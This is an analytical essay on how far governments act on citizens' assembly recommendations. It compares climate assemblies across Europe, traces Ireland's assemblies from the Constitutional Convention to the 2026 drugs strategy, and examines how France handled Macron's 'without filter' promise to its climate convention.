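The usual worldwide figure is the OECD's 2020 finding that authorities implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76% of cases. That is about 42 of the 55 cases with data, out of 289 in total. The true share across all 289 could be anywhere from about 15%, if none of the other 234 cases met that threshold, to over 95%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the data alone cannot narrow the range.

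The known cases may well be better than average. Chwalisz and her colleagues got much of their information from members of Democracy R&D, a network of organisations that run, study and advocate such processes, about the members' own projects. An organiser is more likely to know what became of the recommendations if the authority stayed in touch afterwards, and an authority that stays in touch is probably more inclined to act on them. Projects whose recommendations were ignored are therefore less likely to be among the known cases.

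Another chart in the report shows that authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations in most examples. This is even weaker evidence of influence than the implementation figure.

### Six climate assemblies, with and without a duty

Pfeffer's study is the best comparison so far because it examines whether governments would have acted the same way without the assembly, for each of 488 recommendations from five national assemblies in western Europe and the one in Berlin. Two coders assessed each recommendation against more than 400 documents, and the team drew on 76 expert interviews and surveys, including with officials who had worked on the policies. About two-thirds of the recommendations went further than existing government policy, and only one clearly fell short of it, but governments seldom acted because of the assemblies.

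The six also differed in what the authorities had promised, which gives a rough view of what a duty to respond is worth.

| Assembly | Commitment to its members | Recommendations that changed a decision |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2019–20 | President's promise to pass proposals on "without filter" | 48 (33%) |
| Berlin, 2022 | Minister's commitment to "comply or explain" | 2 (4%) |
| Austria, 2022 | Advisory role | 1 (1%) |
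| Scotland, 2020–21 | Duty in statute to respond within six months | 0 |
| UK, 2020 | No government commitment at the outset | 0 |
| Germany, 2021 | None; a civil-society initiative | 0 |

The evidence was too thin or too contradictory to classify another 62 recommendations. Even if all of these had made a difference, the share across the six assemblies would be 23% rather than 10%. The count stops one to three years after each assembly, when official follow-up had died down, and covers decisions but not whether governments carried them out. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre, agrees that national climate assemblies seem to have had limited influence so far, but warns that their effects may take a very long time to appear.

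Climate Assembly UK shows what happens when the government has no duty to respond. The assembly's report ran to about 550 pages, but its members did not write it themselves, as Duvic-Paoli (2022) explains in *Re-imagining the Making of Climate Law and Policy in Citizens’ Assemblies*. The report summarised their votes on possible futures and policy options, along with their reasoning, whereas members of the French assembly produced 149 measures, some drafted as law. British ministers therefore had fewer definite proposals to accept or refuse. The remit was so broad that members worked on separate topics in smaller groups, and according to research that Pfeffer cites, officials then doubted whether the results represented the whole assembly. Of the British recommendations that changed nothing, 57% added little to what the government already did or planned.

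The German assembly had even less official backing. Civil-society groups organised it shortly before the 2021 election, hoping to influence the next coalition's programme, and nobody in power had agreed to respond to its recommendations.

Scotland and Berlin weaken the apparent case for a duty to respond. Scottish law required ministers to respond, and they answered all 81 recommendations within the deadline, but Pfeffer found that none had changed a decision. Berlin's climate minister went further and promised to comply with its assembly's recommendations or explain why not, but only two made a difference. She used the assembly to put pressure on her coalition partners, and its recommendations fed into the revision of a plan on which experts and interest groups were already advising.

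These results fit the earlier example in which giving stock reasons is no more of a burden to an authority than silence. Outside France, governments often responded by presenting existing or planned policies as if they met the assembly's recommendation. They were not always being evasive, since about four in ten of the recommendations without influence, across all six assemblies, overlapped heavily with current or planned policy. Pfeffer suggests that assemblies should spend more time with policymakers to learn what they are already working on, though this could make the assemblies less independent.

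France is the exception, and researchers disagree about how many of its assembly's proposals survived and in what form. Pfeffer attributes the assembly's influence mainly to the power the president had given it. Officials at the ecology ministry told his team that the assembly's recommendations had helped them win arguments with the economy ministry that they would probably have lost otherwise. A duty to reply does not by itself produce this effect on bargaining inside the government.

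### Has anyone measured the duty itself?

None of these studies isolates the effect of a duty to respond, and comparing assemblies with and without one is misleading.

Authorities do not acquire duties at random. A leader who wants to act, and wants political cover for it, has reason to make generous promises, which will then appear to have caused the action. Scotland may show the opposite bias. Its parliament initiated the assembly, and some people in government regarded it as imposed on them. If legislators write a duty into law because they expect ministers to be reluctant, the duty will be associated with low uptake even if it raises uptake slightly.

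Pfeffer and Newig list several other conditions that accompanied the commitment in France and reinforced one another, including a remit to draft legislation, close involvement by political leaders, repeated follow-up meetings and intense public scrutiny. With only one such case, we can't tell how much influence would have remained if the president had promised only a reasoned reply. Public scrutiny may matter a good deal. Ettlinger and Michels (2025), in *Hybrid Democratic Innovations*, compared processes that combine deliberation with a public vote and found that they affected decisions under two combinations of conditions, both of which included an active effort to engage the wider public.

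The duty to respond also makes influence harder to measure. A government that has to answer every recommendation will produce a long document linking each one to some policy, and a researcher who matches recommendations to documents will find more matches. Uptake would seem to rise even if no decision had changed. Detailed replies can still help researchers who classify them carefully. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, where the parliament must answer each recommendation, researchers sort the replies into categories. Reuchamps (2024), in *Making Deliberative Mini-Publics (DMPs) Better?*, shows that "exists already" has two categories, one for replies that promise to improve the existing policy and one for replies that call it sufficient.

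In a cleaner test, a council could randomly choose half of an assembly's recommendations to receive an itemised reply with reasons and a deadline, and answer the rest in one general letter. After three years, researchers who did not know which recommendations had received which reply could trace what happened to each. The result would be imperfect because officials would still know, and a reason given for one proposal might affect a related one. It would also be awkward to explain the random choice to residents whose proposals received only the general letter.

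## What has the Irish government done with its assemblies' recommendations?

Ireland's parliament has set up six assemblies since 2012 and sent their reports through much the same procedure, so they are something like a series of trials. One report led to a constitutional amendment within a year, and others received no response.

### The procedure

The government proposes an assembly, and the two houses of parliament, the Dáil and the Seanad, set it up by resolution. The resolution contains the terms of reference, which fix the topic, the membership, the timetable and the way the assembly reports back. An assembly usually has 99 members from the lottery and a chair whom the Taoiseach, the prime minister, nominates. The website of Ireland's Citizens’ Assembly describes what happens after the final vote:

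1. The assembly's staff send its report to the members of both houses, with a copy to the Taoiseach.
2. A parliamentary committee examines the recommendations and gives a detailed response.
3. The government replies, stating which recommendations it accepts and how it will carry them out.

Neither parliament nor the government has to adopt an assembly's recommendations, but both undertake in advance to consider them and respond publicly. In April 2023 a minister told the Oireachtas that, for the assembly on biodiversity, the committee would bring its conclusions to both houses for debate and the government would give "a response to each recommendation of the Assembly". The government would also indicate "the timeframe it envisages" for carrying out those it accepted.

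That wording sets no deadline for the government's reply. It commits the government to a timetable for any recommendation it accepts but does not oblige it to give reasons for refusing one, so it falls short of "respond or explain" and favours refusal. The European citizens' initiative has a similar bias.

The government's promise to respond rests on a parliamentary resolution, with no penalty for a late or thin reply, so the main pressure to keep it comes from members of parliament who ask ministers where the reply is. Such questions have limited force. In 2020 the coalition promised four assemblies, including one on education. In July 2024 Pauline O'Reilly, a senator from one of the governing parties, asked in the Seanad for the second time when the education assembly would start. According to the Oireachtas' *Seanad Éireann debate. Commencement matters* (2024), a minister of state replied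 that three departments were involved and that it was unclear which should lead. The official list of assemblies up to October 2024 does not include one on education.

### The Constitutional Convention, 2012–14

The Convention on the Constitution had 66 members of the public, 33 politicians and a chair. It considered eight assigned topics and two that it added, and made 38 recommendations. In July 2018, more than four years after the Convention finished, its research director, David Farrell, published on politicalreform.ie a table of the government's reactions. He found at least some progress on eight of the ten topics.

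The Convention's best-known recommendation was a referendum on same-sex marriage. The government agreed to hold one, and voters approved the change in May 2015. In the same month they rejected another Convention proposal, a lower minimum age for presidential candidates. Other proposals the government had accepted were delayed. It promised a referendum on the voting age for 2015, but in 2018 it was promising one within 18 months. The referendum that removed the offence of blasphemy from the constitution was not held until October 2018.

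On the electoral system, the government rejected five of the ten recommendations. It promised to set up an electoral commission, as the Convention had asked, and to refer the other four to it. This was convenient for the government, which did not have to say whether it agreed with the four proposals, and the commission did not yet exist.

The Convention made 12 recommendations on reforming the Dáil, and the government never formally replied to them. Yet in June 2016 the Dáil changed its standing orders in ways that covered most of what the Convention had recommended. The recommendations were a complete failure if judged by government replies, but one of the Convention's greatest successes if judged by later rule changes. Neither measure shows whether the Convention caused the reforms. A minority government had taken office the month before, and a Dáil without a government majority has its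 own reasons to take more control of its business.

The government did respond to the Convention's proposals on economic, social and cultural rights, but rejected them. They would have been among the most demanding to adopt, since a constitutional right to housing or health care could let judges review budget decisions. Farrell concludes that there had "undoubtedly been some cherry-picking" but also "some quite significant follow through".

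### Abortion, and three topics that nobody took up

The Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18 dealt with five topics. The first was the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which protected the right to life of the unborn and so banned almost all abortions. The assembly voted for a referendum on removing the ban, and its report reached parliament on 29 June 2017.

Parliament set up a special committee with a three-month deadline. According to Quill, in *Ireland’s Citizens’ Assembly on Biodiversity Loss*, the committee worked through each recommendation, voted early on not to keep the amendment in full, and eventually voted for complete repeal. Quill, a legal researcher who had worked in the Irish parliament for seven years, writes that the assembly's overwhelming support for change surprised some politicians. The government accepted the proposal for a referendum, and voters repealed the amendment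 in May 2018, 11 months after the report arrived.

The same assembly's report on an ageing population, which contained 15 recommendations and six ancillary ones, went to parliament on 8 December 2017. Seven months later, Farrell could find no reaction from the government. By then the abortion report, only five months older, had been through a committee, a government decision and a national vote.

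Reports on how the state holds referendums (eight recommendations) and on fixed-term parliaments (seven) reached parliament on 21 June 2018. Farrell's table shows no reply to these either, but it covers only the first few weeks, so that means little. It matters more that parliament did not set up a special committee on any of these three topics. Quill, writing in January 2023, names special committees only on abortion, climate change and gender equality. Presumably no party saw much to gain from championing a fixed-term parliament, and the promise of a reply was too weak to make anyone act.

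### Climate

The assembly's climate report, with 13 recommendations, reached parliament on 18 April 2018, and by July a special committee was in place to consider it. Quill credits this process with prompting Ireland to declare a climate and biodiversity emergency in 2019. However, a declaration is easy to make and doesn't show how many of the 13 proposals changed a policy.

Hamilton's (2025) doctoral thesis, *From Process to Outcomes*, uses interviews, observation and documents to trace how the committee handled the recommendations. Many of them matched what policymakers already preferred. Committee members also knew about weaknesses in the assembly's design, and this influenced how they responded to controversial proposals. Elected politicians can reasonably test whether a recommendation deserves support, but doubts about the process could also be a convenient reason to drop a proposal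 they disliked on other grounds.

Hamilton found that politicians and officials tried to use climate assemblies for their own strategic ends while talking about empowering citizens. He still thinks such assemblies can speed up climate policy.

### Gender equality

The assembly on gender equality, which met online in 2020 and 2021, made 45 recommendations. Parliament gave a special committee nine months to consider them, along with the government's response to each. The committee held 23 public meetings and received more than 60 written submissions. It decided at the outset to work on how to carry out the recommendations and not to reopen the debates behind them.

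The Joint Committee on Gender Equality's *Unfinished Democracy* (2022) contains an action plan, a table that lists each of the assembly's recommendations with the committee's proposed steps, a deadline and what the government had done so far. For example, the assembly wanted carers to be able to earn more before losing their state allowance. The committee noted that from June 2022 a single carer could have an income of €350 a week without losing any of the allowance. It asked ministers to consider raising the limit further and proposed ignoring the income of a carer's partner.

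The table is close to the follow-up report that DemocracyNext recommends, except that parliament wrote it instead of the government. Like other exercises that match actions to recommendations, it can include actions that the recommendations did not prompt. For example, it lists a government early-years strategy published in November 2019, before the assembly had met.

The committee's main priority was the constitution. The assembly had recommended three changes:

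- an explicit reference to gender equality and non-discrimination;
- protection for family life beyond the marital family;
- the replacement of a clause about women's role in the home with one obliging the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care, both at home and in the community at large.

The committee published several options for the wording in July 2022 and consulted lawyers, campaigners and the government. In December it recommended one version and asked for a referendum to be held in 2023. A year later the government announced referendums on family and care for 8 March 2024, according to the Citizens' Assembly.

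The government changed the assembly's terms and left out the gender equality clause. Its care clause would have committed the state to "strive" to support care that family members give one another, which was a weaker obligation and did not cover care in the wider community. Voters rejected the family amendment by about two to one and the care amendment by almost three to one.

This case is hard to classify. The government accepted the idea of a referendum and held one, so a simple count would record the recommendation as adopted. But the public never voted on what the assembly had proposed, so the defeat does not show whether they would have approved it. The Convention had also considered the clause on women in the home, and the government of the day preferred simply to delete it. A vote on deletion was planned for October 2018 but did not take place, and the clause is still in the constitution.

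A duty to give public reasons, item by item, would have been useful here. Ministers would have had to explain why "reasonable measures" had become "strive", and campaigners could have challenged the change before the wording was final.

### Dublin and biodiversity

Parliament set up two assemblies in February 2022. One considered how to govern Dublin and whether it should have a directly elected mayor. That assembly reported in December 2022, and a parliamentary committee responded a year later. In July 2024, 19 months after the report, the government was still preparing its own response.

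The other assembly, on biodiversity loss, agreed 159 recommendations in January 2023, of which 73 were general and 86 applied to particular sectors. Its report went to parliament in March, and the committee on environment and climate action supported all the recommendations in its response on 14 December. The government adopted its reply on 30 October 2024, about 20 months after it received the report and a month before a general election.

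The government's reply was favourable. According to a Citizens' Assembly (2024) press release, 134 of the recommendations were in progress, 15 were already being implemented and 10 would not be implemented. The assembly's chair, Aoibhinn Ní Shúilleabháin, said she was "delighted".

The Irish government classes about 84% of the recommendations on biodiversity loss as "in progress". The Government of Ireland's *Government publishes response to recommendations of the Citizens’ Assembly on Biodiversity Loss* (2024) defines "in progress" and "implemented" as meaning that "elements of the recommendations are incorporated into existing Government policies and strategies". This makes the figure less impressive, because "in progress" could mean anything from a funded programme to a sentence in a plan.

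The assembly may itself have caused some of the overlap between its recommendations and government policy. In December 2022, a month before the final vote, the minister responsible for biodiversity promised to build the assembly's conclusions into the next national biodiversity plan. When the government published its reply, the minister said the assembly had helped to shape that plan. This is plausible, and would mean the assembly influenced policy well before the formal response. But a minister would probably say so even if the assembly had made little difference, and the reply's headline figures do not show which proposals officials took from the assembly and which they already had.

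The assembly also went beyond its terms of reference, which asked it to examine how the state could improve its response to biodiversity loss and did not mention the constitution. In November 2022, 83% of members voted for a referendum on environmental rights. Quill notes that governments had expected constitutional proposals from the assemblies on abortion and gender equality, and wondered whether politicians would take an uninvited one seriously. The committee supported all 159 recommendations, including this one, but its support did not oblige the government to hold a referendum.

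### Drugs

The assembly on drug use waited longest for an answer. It met between April and October 2023 and published 36 recommendations on 25 January 2024. The Irish Times (2024) reported that the assembly's central proposal was for the state to treat drug use primarily as a health issue. Possession would remain illegal, but people caught with drugs for their own use would first have extensive opportunities to use health services voluntarily. The assembly wanted a cabinet committee under the Taoiseach to oversee the change.

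The Citizens' Assembly's press release for the launch, *An Irish Model for an Irish Context* (2024), said the government would "respond speedily". By April a minister was telling the Oireachtas that its response would follow the work of a new joint committee. The assembly had also asked for a draft of the next national drugs strategy by June 2024, but the Department of Health held off developing one, according to the Irish Examiner's *Department of Health holds off developing new national drugs strategy* (2024).

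In this case the committee had to give reasons, because Parliament had asked it to "make a reasoned response to each recommendation", as the Joint Committee on Drugs Use's *Interim Report* records. The committee produced that report in October 2024, and then the general election interrupted its work. The new coalition re-established the committee, which held its first public meeting in September 2025, according to Citywide, a Dublin organisation that campaigns on drugs.

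The government published a draft strategy on 5 February 2026, while the committee was still working. Two weeks later, a minister said the government was still preparing its response to the 36 recommendations and would take the committee's report into account, according to the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate. Question 223* (2026).

The committee reported in June 2026 and went further than the assembly. The first of its 161 recommendations was to repeal the section of the 1977 Misuse of Drugs Act that makes possession a crime (Barnett, *Irish Committee Recommends Decriminalising Drug Possession, But Current Government Isn't Convinced*). Within days, senior figures in Fianna Fáil, one of the two main governing parties, said they did not intend to pursue the proposals (The Irish Times, *Government unlikely to pursue drug decriminalisation proposals*, 2026). The health minister, Jennifer Carroll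 MacNeill, supported decriminalisation, but the justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, had reservations (Burne, *Ministers insist they back previous drugs decriminalisation recommendations*, 2026).

On 1 September the government started a scheme that lets the police refer eligible first-time offenders to health services instead of prosecuting them. In mid-October, almost three years after the assembly's report went to parliament, it published the final strategy for 2026 to 2030, with a first plan of 33 actions. The government said the strategy incorporated its response to both the assembly and the committee (Gleeson, 2026, *Northside TDs slam new National Drugs Strategy*). Criminal penalties for possession remained. An opposition member of the Dáil complained that the government had "ignored or diluted" key recommendations, and an editorial in The Irish Times (2026) called the result "a fudge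 on decriminalisation". The Dáil debated the committee's report in November.

Much of this criticism concerned the committee's proposal, since the assembly had not asked parliament to make possession legal. The referral scheme seems to adopt only part of what the assembly wanted. It offers health services instead of prosecution, but only to people caught for the first time, a limit the assembly did not set in its central proposal. An earlier government had announced a similar scheme for first offences in 2019, four years before the assembly met, so the assembly did not originate the idea, though it may have helped to get the scheme started.

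Replying through a strategy also makes the reply harder to check. The government promised to respond to each of the 36 recommendations, and a plan of 33 actions fulfils that promise only if readers can tell from it which recommendations the government rejected.

### Were the assemblies political cover?

Sceptics can read this record as evidence that Irish assemblies have had little influence. An anonymous commenter beneath Farrell's table on politicalreform.ie argues that junior coalition partners wanted certain referendums, but that proposing them directly would have caused trouble with the conservative wing of the senior partner. In the commenter's view, an assembly let leaders present the idea as the public's, and politicians ignored assemblies when they recommended things that neither politicians nor voters wanted, such as social rights.

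Much of the evidence fits this view. Labour, the junior partner in the coalition that set up the Convention, strongly supported same-sex marriage. Governments choose the topics, and the Taoiseach nominates the chair. Quill writes that the terms of reference have largely shaped how far assemblies can drive constitutional change. Hamilton's findings on climate also fit, and the scheme that followed the drugs assembly was one ministers had already favoured.

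But if the conservative wing of the main party would have obstructed a referendum proposed directly by the government, as the objection assumes, then an assembly that got round the obstruction changed the outcome, or at least its timing. Quill argues that the Convention and the abortion assembly gave politicians the confidence to hold votes they had been avoiding, much as the Brussels panel emboldened the region's transport planners. A sceptic could answer that leaders would have found some other political cover, such as an expert report, and nothing in the record rules this out.

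Abortion is harder for the sceptic to explain than same-sex marriage. A leader who uses an assembly purely as cover should have a fair idea of what it will recommend, but in this case the strength of the vote surprised politicians. The committee then recommended repeal. Its members might have settled for a narrower change, such as an exception for rape, if they had not just seen how far a group of ordinary voters would go. This is a guess, but process tracing could look for such an effect in interviews and committee papers.

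Irish voters have not always agreed with the assemblies' conclusions. Six constitutional questions that assemblies had examined went to referendums between 2015 and 2024. Voters approved the changes on marriage, abortion and blasphemy, and rejected those on the age of presidential candidates, family and care.

Assemblies probably had real influence where somebody in power already wanted a change but was nervous about it. If so, the duty to respond deserves little credit. Ministers who want political cover will respond without being obliged to, and the promise to respond did little for the ageing report, when no minister wanted cover.

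### What the committee stage adds

Unlike most procedures, the Irish one sends the report to a parliamentary committee before the government answers. Quill thinks a special committee is the best way to ensure that elected politicians take a report seriously, mainly because its members have one task and a deadline.

| Assembly | Report reached parliament | Committee finished | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
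| Abortion | June 2017 | Special committee, three-month deadline | Referendum, May 2018 |
| Gender equality | 2021 | Special committee, December 2022 | Referendums on altered wording, March 2024 |
| Dublin | December 2022 | Existing committee, December 2023 | Government reply still pending in July 2024 |
| Biodiversity | March 2023 | Existing committee, December 2023 | Government reply, October 2024 |
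| Drugs | December 2023 | Special committee, June 2026 | Strategy containing the government's reply, October 2026 |

Committees did things that a written reply from a ministry could not have done. The gender equality committee turned general recommendations into draft constitutional wording and dated tasks. Its members came from government and opposition parties, so each large party had people who had studied and publicly supported the proposals. Carroll MacNeill sat on that committee and was also vice-chair of a justice committee that in 2022 recommended decriminalising drug possession. Four years later, as health minister, she still supported decriminalisation. She did not persuade the cabinet, but a minister who has already signed such a report is harder to convince that the idea is absurd.

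A committee can also question ministers after an assembly has ended. In July 2026 O'Callaghan told the drugs committee that decriminalisation would "increase the public use of drugs" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Justice minister clashes with Dáil committee over proposed decriminalisation of drugs*). People can check that claim against the experience of countries that have decriminalised drugs, and it was on the record three months before the strategy appeared. An assembly's chair can help too. In *Reflections from the Chair*, Ní Shúilleabháin (2026), who chaired the biodiversity assembly, describes representing its recommendations as they pass through the political system as part of the job.

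The dates do not show that committees cause action, because Parliament created special committees for the topics that already had the most political attention. Abortion would probably have moved faster than ageing under any procedure. The drugs committee had the same special status as the abortion committee but took ten times as long to finish.

A committee also gives the government a respectable reason to wait. For two and a half years, ministers could answer any question about the drugs assembly by saying that the committee had not finished, though they drafted a strategy in the meantime. And a committee can change what the government has to answer. The drugs committee asked for full decriminalisation, which may have made refusal easier, because ministers could reject that proposal without explaining why they had limited the assembly's more moderate one to first offences.

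The deadlines that Quill values apply only to committees. On biodiversity, the committee took nine months, and the government, which had no deadline, took more than ten months after that.

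## What became of France's promise to pass on climate proposals "without filter"?

Irish governments promised their assemblies a response but sometimes took years to give one. In 2019 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, went further and promised to pass on a citizens' assembly's climate proposals "without filter", but he broke the promise eight days after its members finished their work. Yet the French assembly changed by far the most decisions of the six climate assemblies that Pfeffer compared.

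### How the Convention came about

In November 2018, people in yellow vests began occupying French roundabouts to protest a planned rise in the carbon tax, a lower speed limit on country roads and tax cuts for the rich. The government answered the Gilets Jaunes with a Grand National Debate of 10,000 local meetings and 18 regional conferences of people drawn by lot. A group of activists, the Gilets Citoyens, called for a longer assembly on climate, and President Macron announced one as he closed the debate. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe told the assembly's members that the government had underestimated people's need to be consulted before it made policy (*Discours de M. Édouard Philippe, Premier ministre*, 2019).

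*“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of the Citizens' Convention for Climate, which about thirty researchers followed from the inside. Recruiters contacted 11,400 people from a pool of 300,000 randomly generated phone numbers and chose 190, using quotas for age, gender, education, region, type of settlement and job. Of these, 159 counted as members, though the French call them "the 150". Unlike the organisers of Climate Assembly UK, the French organisers did not ask about attitudes to climate change, and the members turned out to be more concerned about the environment than the general public.

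The first session took place in October 2019. A transport strike and then the pandemic delayed the last one by four months, to June 2020. The CESE, an official advisory council that represents unions, employers and associations, ran the Convention with a governance committee, at a cost of €6.7 million.

The members had to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They worked in five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and work. In return for his promise, Macron wanted texts that the state could use straight away, so six legal experts redrafted the members' ideas as law. Giraudet and colleagues know of no earlier assembly that had this kind of help.

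In June 2020 the members voted on 44 blocks of proposals and passed 43, which together contained 149 measures. Nearly all the blocks got at least 85% of the vote. The exceptions were a cut in the working week from 35 to 28 hours, which the members rejected as unrealistic, and a cut in the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour, which passed with 60%.

The members had not looked at the measures as closely as those high votes suggest. A member who disliked one measure had to reject its whole block or let it through, and each member had helped to draft only about a fifth of the total. Courant (2021), who observed the sessions, reports in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* that tables of about five people wrote the measures and presented them quickly to the other 25 in their group. The full assembly did not spend much time together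 until the last two sessions, when little time remained for debate. This is a reason for somebody to check the proposals before they become law, but Macron had promised that nobody would.

### What Macron promised

At a press conference on 25 April 2019, Macron promised that whatever the convention proposed would go "without filter" to a vote in parliament, to a referendum, or to "direct regulatory application". He described a fairly modest task at the time. The members would redesign state aid for insulating homes and replacing boilers or cars, and would propose other incentives, constraints and funding if they saw a need.

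By 2 July, when the prime minister signed the formal mandate, the assembly's task had grown to proposing ways to meet a national emissions target. The mandate also contained an ordinary duty to respond. According to CESE's announcement the same day, *Convention citoyenne pour la transition écologique* (2019), the government would reply publicly to the proposals and publish a provisional timetable for carrying them out. The members could then comment publicly on the reply. The mandate set no deadline and did not oblige the government to give reasons.

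On 4 October Philippe went further than the mandate and arguably further than the president. He told the members at their first session that the government would turn their proposals into bills and regulations and put the most powerful to a referendum. He added that nothing was off limits. According to *The Citizens' Convention on Climate, what is it?* on the Convention's website, the measures would go "directly" to one of the three destinations.

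Taken literally, Macron's promise guaranteed adoption only for measures the government could enact by regulation. If a measure needed a new law, he undertook to put it before parliament as the members had written it, but deputies could still vote it down. Voters could likewise reject a measure sent to a referendum. The government issues regulations itself, without a vote, so for the motorway speed limit, which ministers can change by decree, "direct regulatory application" could only mean adoption.

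Many people understood Macron's promise to mean that every proposal would be adopted. In a written question to the environment minister, published by the National Assembly, the deputy Paula Forteza objected on behalf of a member of the public that the president had promised to take up the proposals "without filter" and that the government's bill did so only in part. The expectation was natural, because Macron's party and its allies had a majority in the Assembly and a bill he backed would probably have passed in close to its original form.

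Terra Nova (2020), a think tank whose director co-chaired the Convention's governance committee, read the promise more narrowly, as covering only the most finished proposals. This fits the president's request for texts that were ready to use. But his promise of April 2019 applied to whatever came out of the Convention, and he did not say who would decide which proposals were finished enough.

### The referendum the members turned down

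The Convention's mandate let its members bypass ministers and deputies by choosing proposals for a referendum, subject to the president's agreement. Some of the people running the Convention encouraged this more or less openly, but majorities of 60 to 80% of members refused to seek a referendum on their ordinary legislative proposals. They asked for one only on two changes to the constitution and on making ecocide, the severe destruction of the environment, a crime.

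Giraudet and colleagues heard several reasons for this. Some members thought that the public, which had not spent months listening to experts, would vote less wisely than they had. Others expected voters to treat the referendum as a verdict on Macron. Many dreaded having to campaign for their proposals, which was far more than they had agreed to do.

Voters might well have approved the measures proposed for a referendum. In two 2020 surveys of about a thousand people each, more than 65% of respondents supported every one of them. Survey support can collapse during a campaign, and Macron could have blocked the vote anyway. Still, the members' choice left the government to decide on nearly all of their work, and Courant reports that some of them came to regret it.

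### Three refusals, then 146 promises

The members finished on 21 June 2020, and Macron received them at the Élysée Palace on 29 June. He said he supported 146 of the 149 proposals and used what he called three "jokers" to refuse the others:

- a change to the preamble of the constitution, which he said risked placing the protection of nature above all liberties;
- a 4% tax on company dividends to pay for climate measures, which he said would hurt France's competitiveness;
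- the lower motorway speed limit, because he had made a similar mistake before, meaning the limit on country roads that had angered the Gilets Jaunes.

Macron explained these three refusals promptly and in person, which would have been enough if he had promised only to respond or explain. But he had promised to pass the proposals on, and he stopped these before they could go to parliament or a referendum or become law. He had not mentioned jokers in April 2019. A promise limited to recommendations with 80% support could have spared him part of the trouble, since it would not have covered the motorway speed limit.

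Filtering the other 146 proposals took longer. The Connexion's *French President drops climate idea to lower motorway speed* reported that Macron would "consider" nearly all the proposals, a much weaker commitment than passing them on. Over the following months, many were dropped or weakened in talks between ministers, lobbyists, other interested parties and the members, according to Courant. The government shared its drafts with the members at several meetings, and Macron attended one on 14 December.

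By then the environmental coalition Réseau Action Climat had chosen 14 proposals as markers of whether the president kept his word, and its *Les annonces d'Emmanuel Macron passées au crible des marqueurs de la reprise* (2020) checked his June speech against them. In December the coalition reviewed the government's tracking website and judged that about 30 of the 51 measures listed there as wholly or partly implemented fell well short of what the members had asked for, as CDURABLE.info (2020) reported. It complained that the government had found ways to weaken and delay proposals without using another joker.

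The government presented its Climate and Resilience bill on 10 February 2021. It put about 40 of the proposals in the bill and spread the rest over the budget, the post-pandemic recovery plan and various decrees. According to its own impact study, the measures would achieve between half and two-thirds of the emissions target. The High Council on Climate, an independent body that Macron had set up, thought the real effect would be smaller.

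Some filtering was unavoidable. The Convention's own lawyers had warned that several dates in the members' texts were unrealistic, such as those for making shops sell more goods without packaging. But the government did the filtering before the bill reached parliament. If it had submitted the members' drafts and then proposed amendments, ministers would have had to defend each change in public and deputies would have voted on it. Instead, deputies received the government's version, and anyone who preferred the original had to table an amendment to restore it. Deputies from all sides tabled over 7,000 amendments. The two houses agreed on a final text on 20 July 2021.

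Macron accepted one of the three referendums the members had asked for. It would have added to Article 1 of the constitution that the Republic guarantees the preservation of biodiversity and the environment and fights climate change. Both houses of parliament must approve identical wording before a referendum of this kind can take place. The right-wing majority in the Senate objected to the word "guarantee", and by the summer of 2021 the government had given up. This was the closest Macron came to doing what he had said, since he did send the proposal to parliament.

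### Four proposals, from text to law

Two experts, Solange Martin and Patrice Geoffron, gave the members a comparison of the proposals with the government's bill. The consumption section of *Tableau du Groupe d'appui* (Martin and Geoffron, 2021) shows how a proposal could remain in the bill in name but lose most of its effect.

The members wanted to ban advertising, in all media, for the products that emit the most greenhouse gases. The bill banned advertising for fossil fuels. Martin and Geoffron point out that companies hardly advertise these, because the big suppliers promote their brand or their renewable energy instead. The government left out the most polluting cars, although it already had a surcharge on such cars and could easily have used the same list. The members had asked for the ban to start at once, but it would start a year after the law. Martin and Geoffron call the proposal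 "very partially" implemented. During the debates, parliament extended the ban to new cars that emit more than 123 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, but only from 2028.

On packaging, the members wanted all shops to sell 25% of their products loose by 2023, 35% by 2025 and 50% by 2030. The bill required only shops larger than 400 square metres to reach 20%, by 2030. Carbone 4, a climate consultancy, notes that this 20% refers to floor space rather than the share of products on sale, which the members had used, and that the bill set no intermediate targets. The government replied that even its own target meant about four times as much loose produce as shops were selling, and Parliament kept the 20%.

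The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in four hours, but the resulting ban applies only where the train takes under two and a half hours. A decree put the ban into effect in May 2023 and ended three routes, from Paris-Orly to Nantes, Lyon and Bordeaux.

The members wanted ecocide to be a crime, the gravest class of offence in French law, but the government made it a *délit*, one class lower. According to Natura Sciences (2021), a source at the environment ministry said the government had been open about disagreeing with the members on this. That may be so, and it would be better than pretending to agree, but the government had officially refused only three proposals, and this one was among the 146 it had accepted.

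### How the members marked the government

The mandate gave members the right, which most assemblies lack, to meet again and give their opinion of the reply. They did so online from 26 to 28 February 2021. Besides Martin and Geoffron's comparison, they had the legal committee's *Analyse juridique PJL* (Convention citoyenne pour le climat, 2021), which compared the wording of the bill with the members' drafts and explained the legal effect of each difference. A special committee of the National Assembly had postponed its examination of the bill so that deputies could hear the members' verdict first, as Agnès Catoire, a member of the Convention, acknowledged at a hearing that the Assemblée nationale recorded.

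The members then held 58 votes, giving marks out of ten. Giraudet and colleagues reproduce the Convention's published results for the four general questions.

| Question | Votes counted | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do you feel about the government's follow-up? | 96 | 3.3 | 3 |
| How far does it allow France to reach the 40% target fairly? | 92 | 2.5 | 2 |
| How far did the Convention contribute to the fight against climate change in France? | 84 | 6.0 | 7 |
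| How far can citizens' assemblies improve democratic life? | 98 | 7.6 | 8 |

Press reports of the marks differ slightly. Modern Ghana, for example, reported an overall mark of 3.7 for the government, but that was the mark for three of the six themes (transport, food, and production and work). Housing got the lowest mark of the six, 3.4, and the proposals on how to govern climate policy got the highest, 4.1. On individual items, the members gave 2.8 for air travel and 2.7 for ecocide. Their highest mark, 6.1, went to the planned change to Article 1 of the constitution, which the government dropped a few months later.

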